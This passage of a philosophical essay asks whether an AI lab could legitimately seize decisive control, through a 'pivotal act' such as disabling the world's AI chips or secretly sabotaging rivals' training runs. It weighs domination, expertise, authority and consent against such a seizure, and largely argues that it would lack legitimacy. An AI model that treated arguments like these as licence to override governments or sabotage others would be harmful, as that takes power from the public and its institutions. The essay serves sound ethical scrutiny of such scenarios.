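Defenders have a better answer for acts that wouldn't provoke states. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one participant favoured running thousands of very fast software copies of the best human thinkers. No state would lose any property, but the copies would still have to end the danger somehow. If they found a way to build safe AI that was also cheaper and better than the dangerous way, other developers might adopt it voluntarily. Nobody would have imposed anything on them, so the charge of staging a coup would not apply. If the copies only found a better way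 of stopping people, the group would face the same objection as before. A government might also feel threatened by the copies themselves, since they would give a company thousands of brilliant employees who think at many times human speed.

A group could also avoid provoking states by acting secretly, for example by corrupting its rivals' training runs so subtly that they blamed their own engineers. Powell and Thyne exclude secret plots from their data because researchers can't verify them, but that is no reason to think secret rule is milder. If anything, it is worse, because people can't object to a rule they have never heard of. The absence of protest therefore shows little. A better test is whether the group would have to overrule a public decision to build, as it almost certainly would in any act that works by stopping other developers.

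### The kindly master

Even if the group has to govern and means well, which outsiders may have trouble confirming, its good intentions make little difference on the account of freedom that the political philosopher Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to develop. Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will. The more familiar view is that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them.

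The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, an article on the tradition behind Pettit's account, explains the difference with the example of a slave whose master is kind. The law allows the master to whip his slaves whenever he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, his slaves are freer than a cruel master's, and a slave who learns how to please him becomes freer still. Many people find this hard to believe. The slave's life has improved, but he is as much a slave as before. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

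Pettit writes that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". A slave master's capacity to interfere depends on the law and on whether his slaves have anywhere to run. His kindness affects only how often he interferes, so the slaves of a kind master are still unfree. A group with decisive control has this capacity over everyone. Its good intentions affect which rules it chooses and how gently it enforces them, but a tyrant in its position would have the same capacity. If domination is a wrong, the group's benevolence doesn't remove it.

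It also wouldn't help much if the group controlled only AI and left people alone otherwise. Most people would call a colony's independence a gain in freedom, even if the empire had neglected the colony so much that its people hardly noticed it, and even if their own government then interfered with them more. Joseph Priestley made this point about the lightly governed American colonies in the 1760s, writing that the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

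Soares hopes that the people who solve alignment will be sane, humble and egalitarian. He may be right about their characters, but Pettit's republican objection is to the power they would hold, whatever their character. Soares's hope resembles the aim of "mirrors for princes", old books of advice meant to make rulers better people, whereas republicans would rather limit the ruler's power.

A group could limit its power as well as have good character, but republicans disagree about what limits would be enough. Some hold that power stops being arbitrary when effective, commonly known rules reliably control it. Others, including Pettit, hold that the people subject to the power must control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating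 her, because he answers to her for it. A group might publish a single rule forbidding training runs above a certain size, and build an AI that enforces the rule and takes no further orders from anyone, including the group. Much of the domination would disappear by the first standard, but most of it would remain by the second, because the people subject to the AI's power didn't give it that power and couldn't control it. Nobody could correct a mistake in the rule, either.

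### Is everyone dominated anyway?

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that Pettit's standard led to absurd results. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, examines his best-known example, an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby through the 1990s. The general never used them, and Gaus, who lived far away, knew nothing about him. Gaus granted that he would have been a little less secure than he thought. But by Pettit's account he would also have been less free, and would have become freer when the general gave up his missiles, which Gaus found hard to accept. Other critics go further and point out that a large enough group of people could overpower any of us, so if that counts as domination, nobody has ever been free of it.

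Bryan accepts that the general dominates people and denies that this is absurd. He thinks such a case reveals a gap in the institutions that protect people, one that governments could close, such as poor tracking of old weapons. He counts only interference that is deliberate and able to affect someone's standing as a citizen. Following Pettit, he distinguishes powers that people already have, where the mere possibility of abuse is a problem, from powers they might acquire, where it matters how likely they are to acquire them. A gang that has never formed and probably never will is therefore not much of a threat to freedom.

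None of these limits helps the group, because it already has its power, uses it on purpose, and decides what parliaments may permit. Someone who agrees with Gaus about the general can still think the group dominates everyone, because Gaus's example depends on the general not affecting anyone's life.

The example also raises a different problem for the critic. Before any pivotal act, several companies may each be close to having an AI that could overpower everyone else. A defender can compare them to generals who have missiles or soon will, and describe the pivotal act as disarming all but one. A critic might answer that several powers can check one another, and that disarming the rest would leave nobody to check the last one. Armies often do check one another, but it is less clear that AI systems would if any one of them could destroy the world alone.

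Domination can't be the only thing that matters, because it is limited to deliberate interference. A careless company that kills everyone by accident has dominated nobody, unless the AI itself counts as an agent that interferes. Someone who cared only about domination would have to prefer that company to a careful one that saves everyone by force, since the careful company has dominated them all.

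Republicans can accept this, since freedom in their sense is one good among others. Family life is valuable even though parents have a great deal of uncontrolled power over small children, but that doesn't make the power itself valuable. Laws that gave children rights took some of that power away, and families were better for it.

A defender can therefore say that a dominated life is better than none, and that seems right. If a slave ship pulls a sailor out of the sea, he has good reason to be glad it came, but the rescue doesn't make him the captain's property. The comparison with families also suggests that the group should hold no more power than it needs to prevent the catastrophe. It is hard to see why preventing it would require, for example, keeping the only advanced AI in the world and selling access to it.

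The alternative to domination is also rarely certain death. Suppose a company's attempt would cut the risk of catastrophe by about seven percentage points but carry a one in five chance of leaving the company in decisive control. Sensible people might disagree about whether to accept that exchange, but the company would be deciding for all of them.

### "What makes you boss?"

Understanding the danger better than others doesn't by itself give a company the right to decide for them. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, calls the step from "I know best" to "I should rule" the *expert/boss fallacy*, and answers anyone who takes it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) doesn't deny that some people know better than others what governments should do, or that they might judge more accurately than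 any democratic procedure could. A doctor likewise knows more than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Knowing more than others gives a group the right to rule only if some principle connects the two. In a debate on Cato Unbound, an online journal, Estlund considered the obvious one, that whoever actually knows best may make laws and enforce them. Under that principle, he wrote, people could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholics were correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only Catholics would have to decide.

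His second remark applies rather well to AI. Two sincere labs could disagree about what to destroy: one would destroy all the chips because it believes any further progress will kill everyone, while the other would destroy only a dictatorship's chips because it believes a general halt would hand that dictatorship the world. They can't both be right about what to do, but each thinks it is, so each would treat the principle as permission, and in practice the lab with the stronger AI would get its way.

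People can also agree with a rule and still object to who makes it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) accepts that nobody can responsibly give unverified strangers an AI that helps make pathogens. But it objects that others are choosing some of the tradeoffs about AI for a free people "in the dark".

Estlund's own principle connecting knowledge to authority is an *acceptability requirement*. Superior knowledge can justify someone's political authority only if the claim that this person knows better is acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a man who thinks his race should rule the others can't block a justification by rejecting it. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, Estlund argues, it wouldn't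 follow that governments may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He suspects that no division of the public into people who know and people who don't would pass this test.

In place of rule by the knowers he proposes something like a jury trial. A jailer may be certain that a prisoner is innocent, and may even be right, but after a properly conducted trial he has a duty not to open the cell. The verdict binds him because of how the jury reached it. Evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation tend to produce correct verdicts, and all qualified points of view can recognise this tendency. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for a similar reason, even when the laws are mistaken, though within limits. (The full argument also uses his idea of normative consent, on which a refusal doesn't count when it would be wrong to refuse.)

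A lab that overrules governments because it is sure they are wrong about AI looks a lot like that jailer. Its defenders might answer that there has been no trial, since most legislatures have never properly heard the evidence. That is a fair answer if a legislature has ignored the question, but a poor one if it has listened to both sides and decided to take the risk.

### Raz's theory, and why it suits the group

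The group's best defense is Joseph Raz's view that authority is a service that helps people act on the reasons they already have. On his view, authority can be legitimate even if people haven't agreed to it and it isn't acceptable to every reasonable point of view.

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) adapts the theory to experts, using the example of a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation but can tell another passenger how to do it. The passenger already has a duty to help, and the best way to help is to do what the doctor says. So the passenger ought to follow the orders because the doctor gave them, and ought not to weigh them against their own views about resuscitation.

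An AI lab might see itself as the doctor. Everyone already has a very strong reason not to build a machine that kills everyone, and the lab can tell better than others which training runs would do that. Other developers would be less likely to cause a disaster if they followed the lab's instructions, so on this theory they have a duty to do so. This is a serious argument, and asking "what makes you boss?" doesn't defeat it, because the argument is an answer to that question.

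Viehoff thinks expertise doesn't normally justify political authority. In the theory he criticizes, an expert's orders have authority because they make up for other people's poor judgment. He objects that they can do this only if those people can tell who the expert is. In an invented example, a government judges correctly 70% of the time whether a training run is too dangerous, and the best lab does so 90% of the time. Several labs claim to be the best and give conflicting orders. If the other labs' orders were always wrong, a government that picked the best lab with probability *q* would be right 0.9*q* of the time, which beats 70% only when *q* is above about 78%. If the other labs' orders were right half the time, picking the best lab just over half the time would be enough. On this argument, even the lab with the best judgment has no authority over people who can't identify it.

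Political authority also requires that most people be able to identify the same expert. The US government might choose an American lab and the Chinese government a Chinese one, and each might be right that the lab it chose has better judgment than it does. Neither lab would then have authority over the world. Viehoff thinks moral disagreement makes this problem especially hard. People who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker, because they can tell whether the shoes fit. But they can judge someone's record on moral questions only by their own moral views, so people with different moral views will tend to choose different experts.

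A defender can reply that this hardly matters here, because almost every moral view condemns human extinction. The lab needs expertise only in whether a machine is dangerous, and people can at least partly check that by looking at how well it predicted smaller failures. I think this is the strongest argument for the group, and it could perhaps support a narrow authority to tell developers that a particular run is too dangerous. But the doctor's orders are conditional. They tell the passenger how to save a life, but don't settle how saving it compares with everything else the passenger cares about. A lab that governed AI would constantly have to make such comparisons, for example between a slightly safer world and an earlier treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and its skill at predicting failures would be little help with them.

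People could all follow the same leader without knowing who the expert is, as small children obey their parents without knowing that parents judge better. For example, everybody could obey whoever controls the chips, though that control is evidence of strength rather than wisdom. Viehoff calls policies of this type opaque and doubts that they are worth adopting in politics.

He also distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. Even if the office goes to the wrong candidate, only that candidate has its powers. A lab's staff may be by far the best people to advise or run a public agency for AI safety, but they would still have to be appointed.

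### Caplan and Brennan

Bryan Caplan, the economist whose attack on the rationality of voters started the Cato Unbound debate, replies to Estlund's question in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's argument is circular. If only unreasonable views are disqualified, and popular views count as reasonable because they are popular, then democracy wins by definition. Caplan considers the economic views of the average American "at least moderately crazy and vicious", and asks how wrong a majority can be before Estlund would deny its right to rule.

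Estlund had admitted that defining the boundaries of the reasonable would take work, so Caplan has found a real gap. But Estlund doesn't rest his case on superior numbers, which a lynch mob can easily have over a jury. A lab could not fill the gap by deciding for itself which of its critics are crazy, because then any lab could pass the test. Caplan's own remedy for bad voting is to rely less on democracy and more on private choice and free markets, which is an awkward precedent for a group that wants to impose a ban on private companies worldwide.

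Estlund also gave a reason to distrust the better educated that applies to AI researchers. Caplan's research controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund thought some other trait might go with education and narrow people's moral vision, and that reasonable citizens could worry about it. The staff of one AI company often live in the same city and read the same forums, and many own shares in their employer. Their estimate of the danger might still be sound, but one can reasonably wonder whether these shared circumstances bias their view of who should be in charge.

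The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that expertise doesn't give anyone authority over others. Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes his example of a nutritionist, who may not force a diet on you even if it would do you good. But Brennan argues that when some citizens are morally unreasonable, ignorant or incompetent about politics, that is a reason not to grant them political authority over others. He uses this *anti-authority tenet* to defend a system in which badly informed people can't vote.

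A similar argument is a good one for restricting reckless AI developers. A company that doesn't understand its own system shouldn't be allowed to risk everyone's lives, and people don't need special wisdom to say so. But that doesn't entitle the most careful developer to impose the restrictions. Taking the vote from some citizens leaves the rest in charge, perhaps many millions of them, whereas taking AI from every developer but one leaves a single company in charge. That company would have to pass the same test, and it could be competent at AI without being competent at politics.

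One reader of Caplan's post also suggested that well-informed people might become much more self-serving if their votes were likely to decide the outcome. They give better answers than others in surveys, but nothing depends on those answers. The choices of a group with decisive control would always decide the outcome.

### A lab that is right

Suppose a lab correctly concludes that the next generation of models will kill everyone, no matter who trains it. Some experts agree. Others think, as Rohin Shah does, that such a catastrophe is plausible but unlikely, and governments side with them. The lab disables the world's AI chips and keeps them disabled.

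On Pettit's account, everyone is now dominated, and would be just as dominated if the lab's prediction had been false. The truth of the prediction affects only whether the domination was worth it.

Estlund's test depends on whether the doubters' view is a qualified one. Researchers who study the evidence and reach the other conclusion are plainly neither crazy nor vicious. The general public has another ground for doubt. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer at University College Cork, charges that the builders of AI have presented themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", the people who must stand between civilization and its destroyer. He observes that this role conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a small number of people.

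His charge doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since people who profit from a warning can still be right. It also applies less well to Amodei, who has asked for legislation that would bind his own company, and to Yudkowsky, whose institute doesn't sell AI models. But it is reasonable to be suspicious when a company says that only it can save you, and under Estlund's requirement, reasonable doubt is enough to defeat a claim to authority. The lab therefore has no authority over the doubters, even though they are mistaken and will die if it does nothing. Estlund's argument doesn't establish that it was wrong to disable the chips, but it does mean that an engineer in Lyon who starts to repair them isn't disobeying anyone she has a duty to obey, though she may be doing something terrible for other reasons.

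Caplan's argument is more favorable to the lab, because the lab is right and he gives weight to being right. But he was defending people who can accurately say that they know best, and outsiders dispute whether the lab does. Brennan's principle would count against any incompetent government or developer, but a government that listened to serious experts on both sides and chose wrongly is not obviously incompetent.

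On Raz's theory, the answer depends on what outsiders could have known. If the evidence was public and good enough for them to recognise that this lab judged better than they did, the lab could have authority even over people who stubbornly refused to look. Viehoff's version requires that people be able to identify the expert, even if they don't. If the decisive evidence stayed inside the lab, or if outsiders couldn't tell it from a rival's equally confident claims, the lab had no authority, even if it was right. So the theory gives a lab that expects to need authority a strong reason to publish what it knows.

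But publishing would make the lab's rule harder to justify in another way, because governments that can see the lab is right can usually forbid the dangerous training themselves. The exception is when each government sees the danger but none will stop unless the others do, which is roughly what Wentworth and Yudkowsky expect. Those governments would need somebody to coordinate them, but knowledge of AI alone would not make the lab the right coordinator.

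## Could the people affected be said to have consented?

A lab whose knowledge doesn't entitle it to govern might seek people's consent instead. If governments hired it to coordinate a halt, it would be working for public bodies and would no longer count as a private group. The harder case is a lab that acts alone and then claims that people consented in some less obvious way, would have consented, or had no right to refuse.

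### Actual and tacit consent

In the scenario, nobody outside the company agrees to a pivotal act, because nobody outside it knows what is coming. Employees have signed contracts, investors have bought shares, and many customers have accepted terms of service. But a customer who clicks "accept" to get help with a spreadsheet has agreed to rules about using a chatbot, not to let the company decide whether her country can build a data centre. She also couldn't agree to that for a neighbour who has never used the product. Lazar thinks the right to govern has to come from democratic authorisation, so having more customers wouldn't give the company that right.

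Even clear consent doesn't always count. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, imagines lending your car to somebody without knowing that they have no driving licence. Your consent is arguably *null*, meaning that it has no moral effect. Threats can also make consent null, which is a problem for any company that takes control first and then asks people for their consent.

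Suppose, though, that everybody on Earth freely agreed, knowing all the facts. The philosopher David Copp points out that Estlund's acceptability requirement conflicts with the plausible idea that such an agreement would be enough. Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, accepts the conflict and rejects the idea. He sees no reason to hold middle-aged citizens to a justification they accepted in college, though he allows that contracts for cars and homes can bind people to what they agreed to earlier. A ban on advanced AI might last for decades. If Estlund is right, consent given in its first year would not justify the ban to people who later had good reasons to object.

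John Locke based government on consent, but he knew that most people had never expressly given any. He argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads has tacitly consented to its laws. Cynthia Stark explains in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) that tacit consent is a kind of actual consent, in which an action such as accepting a benefit serves as the sign of agreement. A lab could try to argue that everyone who goes on living in the world it has made safe is enjoying a benefit, and so has perhaps accepted its terms.

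David Hume thought Locke's solution was absurd for anyone who couldn't realistically leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to go abroad. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since he would have to jump into the sea to escape it. The peasant could at least imagine living in another country, but a group with decisive control over AI would set the rules everywhere, so staying couldn't count as agreement because nobody could leave. People also couldn't decline protection from extinction, and Robert Nozick and others have described cases in which people don't seem to owe anything for benefits they can't avoid.

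Hume's reply is also a problem for critics of a pivotal act, because it applies equally to ordinary governments. Hardly anyone has consented to the state they live in, which Edmundson (2011) calls the "problem of massive nonconsent". A defender can fairly ask why a company should need consent when states such as France have never had it. Simmons would answer that these states have no right to obedience either. Most philosophers don't want to go that far, so they look for another basis for the state's claims. Rawls, for example, thought that people have a natural duty to support just institutions that already exist and apply to them.

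The lack of consent therefore can't be the whole difference between a company and a state. But a state that holds elections and lets courts overrule it has another basis for legitimacy, and the company would need its own. Its leaders couldn't credibly appeal to a duty to support existing institutions while overruling most of them.

### The unconscious patient

The lab's most promising argument appeals to *hypothetical consent*, the consent people would give under specified conditions. A blood transfusion normally requires the patient's consent, but most people think doctors may give one to an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because she would have agreed if she had been awake. The lab can say that people would likewise agree to a pivotal act if they understood the danger.

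David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) also discusses a case that looks even closer to the lab's. You are about to step onto a bridge, unaware that it is unstable. A stranger knows, but you share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived, so he holds you back. Although you are awake and trying to cross, he may be right to stop you, because you would have changed your plans if you had known the bridge was unstable.

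Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to this way of arguing while criticising Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. In a passage that Stark quotes, Dworkin says that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Someone's good reasons for agreeing to a rule may also be good reasons for enforcing it, but the imaginary agreement adds nothing to them.

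In Stark's example, if she agrees to pay a man $25 to weed her garden, he has a right to the money once he has done it. If he weeds it uninvited, he has no right to take anything from her, even if she would have agreed to pay him $25. Enoch compares hypothetical consent, when it is meant to replace actual consent, to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person.

The lab's argument illustrates Dworkin's point about reasons. The lab says that it may impose a ban because informed people would agree to it, and that they would agree because AI will probably kill them otherwise. The argument therefore rests on the danger, and the appeal to consent adds nothing. The claim about the danger may be strong, but the lab could have made it without mentioning consent, and it bears more on whether the ban is justified than on who has the right to impose it.

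Enoch doesn't think this rules out hypothetical consent altogether. He imagines another unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment against blood transfusions. Survival would be just as good for her as for the original patient, so the reasons for saving them are equally strong. Yet there seems to be a moral difference between them, and the natural way to describe it is that only the original patient would have agreed. It matters to the doctor that she would have agreed, but not why. She might be afraid of death, love her family, or want to finish a philosophy paper.

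Enoch explains the difference by separating two things people value about autonomy. *Nonalienation* means that your life goes according to your own deep commitments. *Sovereignty* means having the last say over what is yours to decide. His example of sovereignty is a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He has no deep commitment to salt, but it is his dinner and he has asked for it. She couldn't justify refusing by saying that he wouldn't want any if he were better informed.

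Hypothetical consent can show that an action respects someone's deep commitments, but it can't give them the final say. Enoch argues that people care very much about having a say in politics, and concludes that attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". He grants that governing in line with everyone's deepest commitments would count in a dictatorship's favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. Similarly, if nearly everybody wants to survive, the lab can truthfully say that its rule does something important for them, but not that they chose it.

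Stark is more favourable to hypothetical consent, but her defence gives the lab only part of what it needs. She thinks Dworkin's objection does not apply when a theory uses hypothetical consent to show that a principle is a good one, because real people have a reason to follow a principle that rational and well-informed people would choose. (Stark calls such a principle "legitimate", which corresponds to "justified" in this report.) A rule against training AI systems that nobody can control might well pass this test.

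On Stark's account, a state may coerce citizens only if they have an obligation to follow its rules, and hypothetical consent doesn't create that obligation. If the argument for coercion rests on consent at all, she writes, "only actual consent sanctions coercion". Her theory could give the lab an excellent rule to recommend, but the lab also wants to force people to follow the rule, and hypothetical consent doesn't justify that.

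### When the patient is awake

The doctor in the emergency room guesses what the patient would want because the patient can't be asked. The lab can't justify guessing for that reason, since billions of adults could answer a question about AI. Enoch thinks it matters whether a patient is awake. In one of his examples, a patient refuses a transfusion only because of an anxiety about needles, which he doesn't identify with and would like to be rid of. If the patient passes out, the main objection to treating him goes away. While he is conscious and refusing, treating him is harder to justify, even though his reason is poor, because the decision is his.

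If the lab has no time to ask, as may be true for an hour or a week, the bridge case supports acting without consent. But the stranger at the bridge may hold you only until the interpreter arrives. Once you know that the bridge is unstable, it is much less clear that he may stop you if you still want to cross, at least when nobody else will fall with you. In the AI case everyone else would be harmed too, which gives other people a good reason to stop a reckless developer. But that reason is to protect third parties, and it doesn't show that the developer or anyone else has consented.

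Another excuse for not asking is that it would reveal the plan, and rivals would then hide their chips and governments would send the police. This prediction may be right, but it weakens a claim of hypothetical consent because it assumes that many of the people concerned would refuse. A doctor who waits for a patient to fall asleep because he expects her to say no has a much weaker claim to her consent than the emergency room doctor does.

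The lab could answer that people would refuse only because they don't understand the danger, and that what matters is what they would say if they did. Their answer would depend on what "understanding" includes. If it means knowing the evidence, some people who know it very well, such as Rohin Shah, think catastrophe is unlikely and might refuse. If it means sharing the lab's conclusion that everyone will die, agreement is nearly guaranteed, but only because the lab has made its own opinion a condition of understanding.

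There may also be political equivalents of the Christian Scientist. Someone whose grandparents fought for their country's independence might prefer a considerable risk of disaster to living under a foreign company's orders. Other people needn't simply give way to her choice, since it would affect them too, but it would be false to say that she consents to the company's control.

### Refusals that don't count

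Estlund offers a way around refusal that doesn't require guesses about what people are like. After a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured turns to a passenger called Joe and says, "You! I need you to do as I say!" Joe refuses, which is wrong of him, at least in most versions of the story. If authority always requires consent, he has still escaped hers because, as Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this hard to believe, and thinks Joe has to obey her whether or not he agrees.

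The theory behind the example, *normative consent*, goes like this:

1. If Joe freely agreed to do as the flight attendant says, he would be under her authority.
2. Consent is sometimes null, for example when someone gives it under threat, and there is no obvious reason why a refusal could never be null as well.
3. A refusal to accept authority is null, at least in many cases, when it is wrong to refuse.
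4. When a refusal is null, the moral situation is the same as if the person had agreed. So Joe is under the flight attendant's authority.
5. It makes no difference if she never asked him. He would have been under her authority whichever answer he gave, so he hasn't lost a real choice.

Estlund means authority in the full sense. Suppose the flight attendant tells Joe to fetch bandages, and he correctly believes it would be wiser to secure the drinking water first. Unless the stakes are especially high, he should still fetch the bandages, because she is in charge. If he only had to do what was best for the injured, his duty to follow her would end as soon as she made a mistake.

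A lab could easily appeal to this theory. It too claims to have the relevant training and to face an emergency, and it can accuse anyone who refuses to cooperate of risking everyone's life. Under the fifth step, it doesn't even have to ask. But this appeal faces several difficulties, and the most serious comes from Estlund's own account of what a null refusal does.

Estlund points out that a wrongful refusal is often still binding. If a friend has lent you her car several times and you refuse to lend her yours for a trip to the cinema, you may be behaving badly, but she still can't take it. He suggests that refusing sex can be wrong in a marriage, yet the refusal still forbids the other person to go ahead. He admits that he has no general rule for telling such cases from Joe's. But he notes that treating your refusal to lend the car as null would let someone interfere with your property,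 whereas the nullity of a refusal to accept authority "does not permit anyone to do anything". It gives Joe a duty to obey the flight attendant's orders if she gives them, but it doesn't settle whether she may give them or physically force him to comply.

Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, draws the same distinction between a state's authority and its permission to enforce its commands. Normative consent is a theory only of authority. If it worked for the lab, a rival developer would have a duty to stop training when the lab told it to. But that duty wouldn't give the lab permission to melt the rival's chips, which the lab plans to do because it expects the rival to disobey.

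It is also doubtful that refusing the lab would be wrong in the way that Joe's refusal is. The flight attendant needs Joe's help. Estlund likewise argues that people ought to promise to obey the state because the promise would do some good. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected that a society which already runs well might get enough cooperation without such promises. Estlund replied that people would comply with the law far more than they do now if they thought they had a duty to. He cited an official estimate that simple tax evasion cost the United States $353 billion in 2001. If promises would increase compliance enough, people ought to make them.

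When a group's machines can find and destroy every unauthorised chip, its ban works just as well even if everyone in Brazil refuses to recognise its authority, so it is hard to see what wrong Brazilians do by refusing. The group would have a better argument that people should recognise its authority if it needed their help, for instance to inspect data centres. But then people could defeat the ban by withholding their help, and the group wouldn't have decisive control.

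Someone may have strong reasons to do what another person says without being under that person's authority. William Edmundson imagines a man nicknamed "Foghorn" who starts ordering people around after the plane crash. Because his voice carries, the passengers should follow him if that is the only way to coordinate. Estlund agrees that Foghorn has no authority, since the passengers can ignore him as soon as he points them the wrong way. Estlund also discusses a tyrant who will cause havoc unless people obey his petulant child. They ought to do what the child says, but the child has no right to rule them. After a pivotal act, people might likewise be wise to obey the lab, because it could be the only body able to coordinate AI policy or because it could be too dangerous to cross.

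The flight attendant also has a role that somebody gave her and that Joe can recognise, and she is asking for help over the next few hours. Joe would do nothing wrong if he refused to let her decide which airlines may fly for the next thirty years. The importance of the task wouldn't make his refusal wrong either. Estlund observes that even if his own religion were true and a temple to his god might be enormously valuable, you wouldn't be obliged to obey his orders to help build it. He has since described normative consent as a "provisional leap", an attractive idea that he wants to explore but hasn't proved, so it would be a weak basis for worldwide rule even without these problems.

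### Defending people who don't want it

A defender might drop the claim to authority and say that the lab is simply protecting people from an attack. Normally you don't need a victim's consent to stop a murderer. But Jonathan Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, asks whether you may still intervene if the victim tells you not to.

In Parry's example, a man is sawing through the cable of a lift because he hates the person inside. A passer-by could stop him by shooting him, but the victim is deeply committed to non-violence and refuses the help. Many philosophers think the passer-by must not shoot, because the victim has the right to decide about their own life. Seth Lazar disagrees. He argues that a life is valuable from everybody's point of view, and that its owner can't remove that value by declaring it gone. Parry replies that the same argument would let a doctor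 force a transfusion on a patient who had competently refused one on religious grounds, a conclusion almost nobody accepts.

On Parry's account, the rescuer needs there to be no valid refusal, so people who are asleep or too young to decide don't block a rescue. The lab can meet this requirement much more easily than a requirement that everyone say yes.

Consent is harder to judge for groups, because their members disagree. Parry puts five people in the lift, four of whom refuse to let anyone defend them with violence, while the fifth wants the passer-by to shoot. It seems clear that the passer-by may shoot, since the four have no right to make the fifth die for their principles. Jeff McMahan and others conclude that refusal hardly matters in large groups, where nearly always somebody hasn't refused. If they are right, the lab could ignore even a worldwide referendum that went against it,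 provided that its defence of the remaining people was otherwise justified.

Parry accepts the verdict about the lift but rejects this conclusion. The passer-by harms only the attacker, whereas rescuers in a war or a revolution usually harm innocent people as well, and have to show that they do enough good to justify that harm. Parry argues that each person can forbid others to use benefits to that person as a reason for acting, so if you validly refuse rescue, the benefit to you no longer counts towards justifying harm to bystanders. In some cases, then, a single refusal could make it wrong to defend a large group.

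Suppose that a pivotal act that destroyed the world's AI chips would cut the risk of human extinction by five percentage points, but would kill 50 million bystanders through failures in hospitals and supply chains. Suppose also that the act has to save at least five lives for each one it takes. (All these numbers are invented.) With eight billion people alive, the act would save 400 million lives on average, and it would need to save at least 250 million. If a share *s* of the people at risk validly refuse, only 400 million × (1 − *s*) of the lives saved count, which is less than 250 million when *s* is greater than 37.5%. With fewer refusals than that, the act would pass Parry's test despite the objections. If it killed only one million bystanders, it would pass unless almost 99% of people refused.

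So mass refusal matters on Parry's account, but less so when the danger is greater and the method less harmful. That could encourage a defender of the seizure. But Parry also denies that victims have a duty to accept defence for the sake of the others in danger. If he is right, their refusals aren't wrong, and the defender can't use Estlund's theory to nullify them.

The attackers in the AI case are also unusual, because most AI developers believe that they are building something useful. They look less like the man with the saw than like another attacker in Parry's examples, who mistakenly and partly excusably thinks he is saving innocent lives. Parry assumes that killing that attacker in self-defence is still permissible, but he finds the case for respecting the victim's refusal especially strong there. The passer-by who saves the people in the lift also doesn't go on to run the building,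 so an argument that permits the rescue doesn't settle whether she would be permitted to do that.

### What the public says it wants

There is some evidence of what people think about advanced AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

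The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and reported that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute wants a prohibition, so it has an interest in such results, but other pollsters have found similar attitudes. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup's question is useful because it includes a drawback of regulation, which many questions about safety leave out.

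These answers are good evidence that many people would welcome a restriction, but they don't show that people have consented to whoever imposes it. Gallup asked what the government should do, and someone who wants the government to make rules hasn't agreed that a company may make them if the government doesn't. In January 2025 YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI. About 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans, but only 9% trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when they discuss regulation.

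A pollster could ask people directly whether they would accept a worldwide ban that one AI company enforced and no government could reverse. That would be the right question to ask, but even a large majority in favour wouldn't amount to consent from everyone else, including people in countries where nobody was asked.

The existing polls raise a further problem for the lab, because it probably has to build an extremely powerful AI before it can carry out a pivotal act, and people who want nobody to build superhuman AI until it is safe object to that too. The lab can't easily cite their opinion as support for the ban while building such an AI itself. It might reply that it would gladly stop if everyone else did, but that is a different policy from a pivotal act, and one that the public seems to prefer.

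### Nobody consented to the race

Defenders of a pivotal act can argue that the public never consented to the AI race either. Several companies are racing to build machines that some of their own leaders say might cause human extinction. A farmer in Kenya could die because of what one of these companies does next year, though she has no vote in California and no shares in any AI company. On this argument, if it is wrong to impose something this serious on people without their consent, the race is already wrong, and if it isn't wrong, the group carrying out the pivotal act doesn't need consent either.

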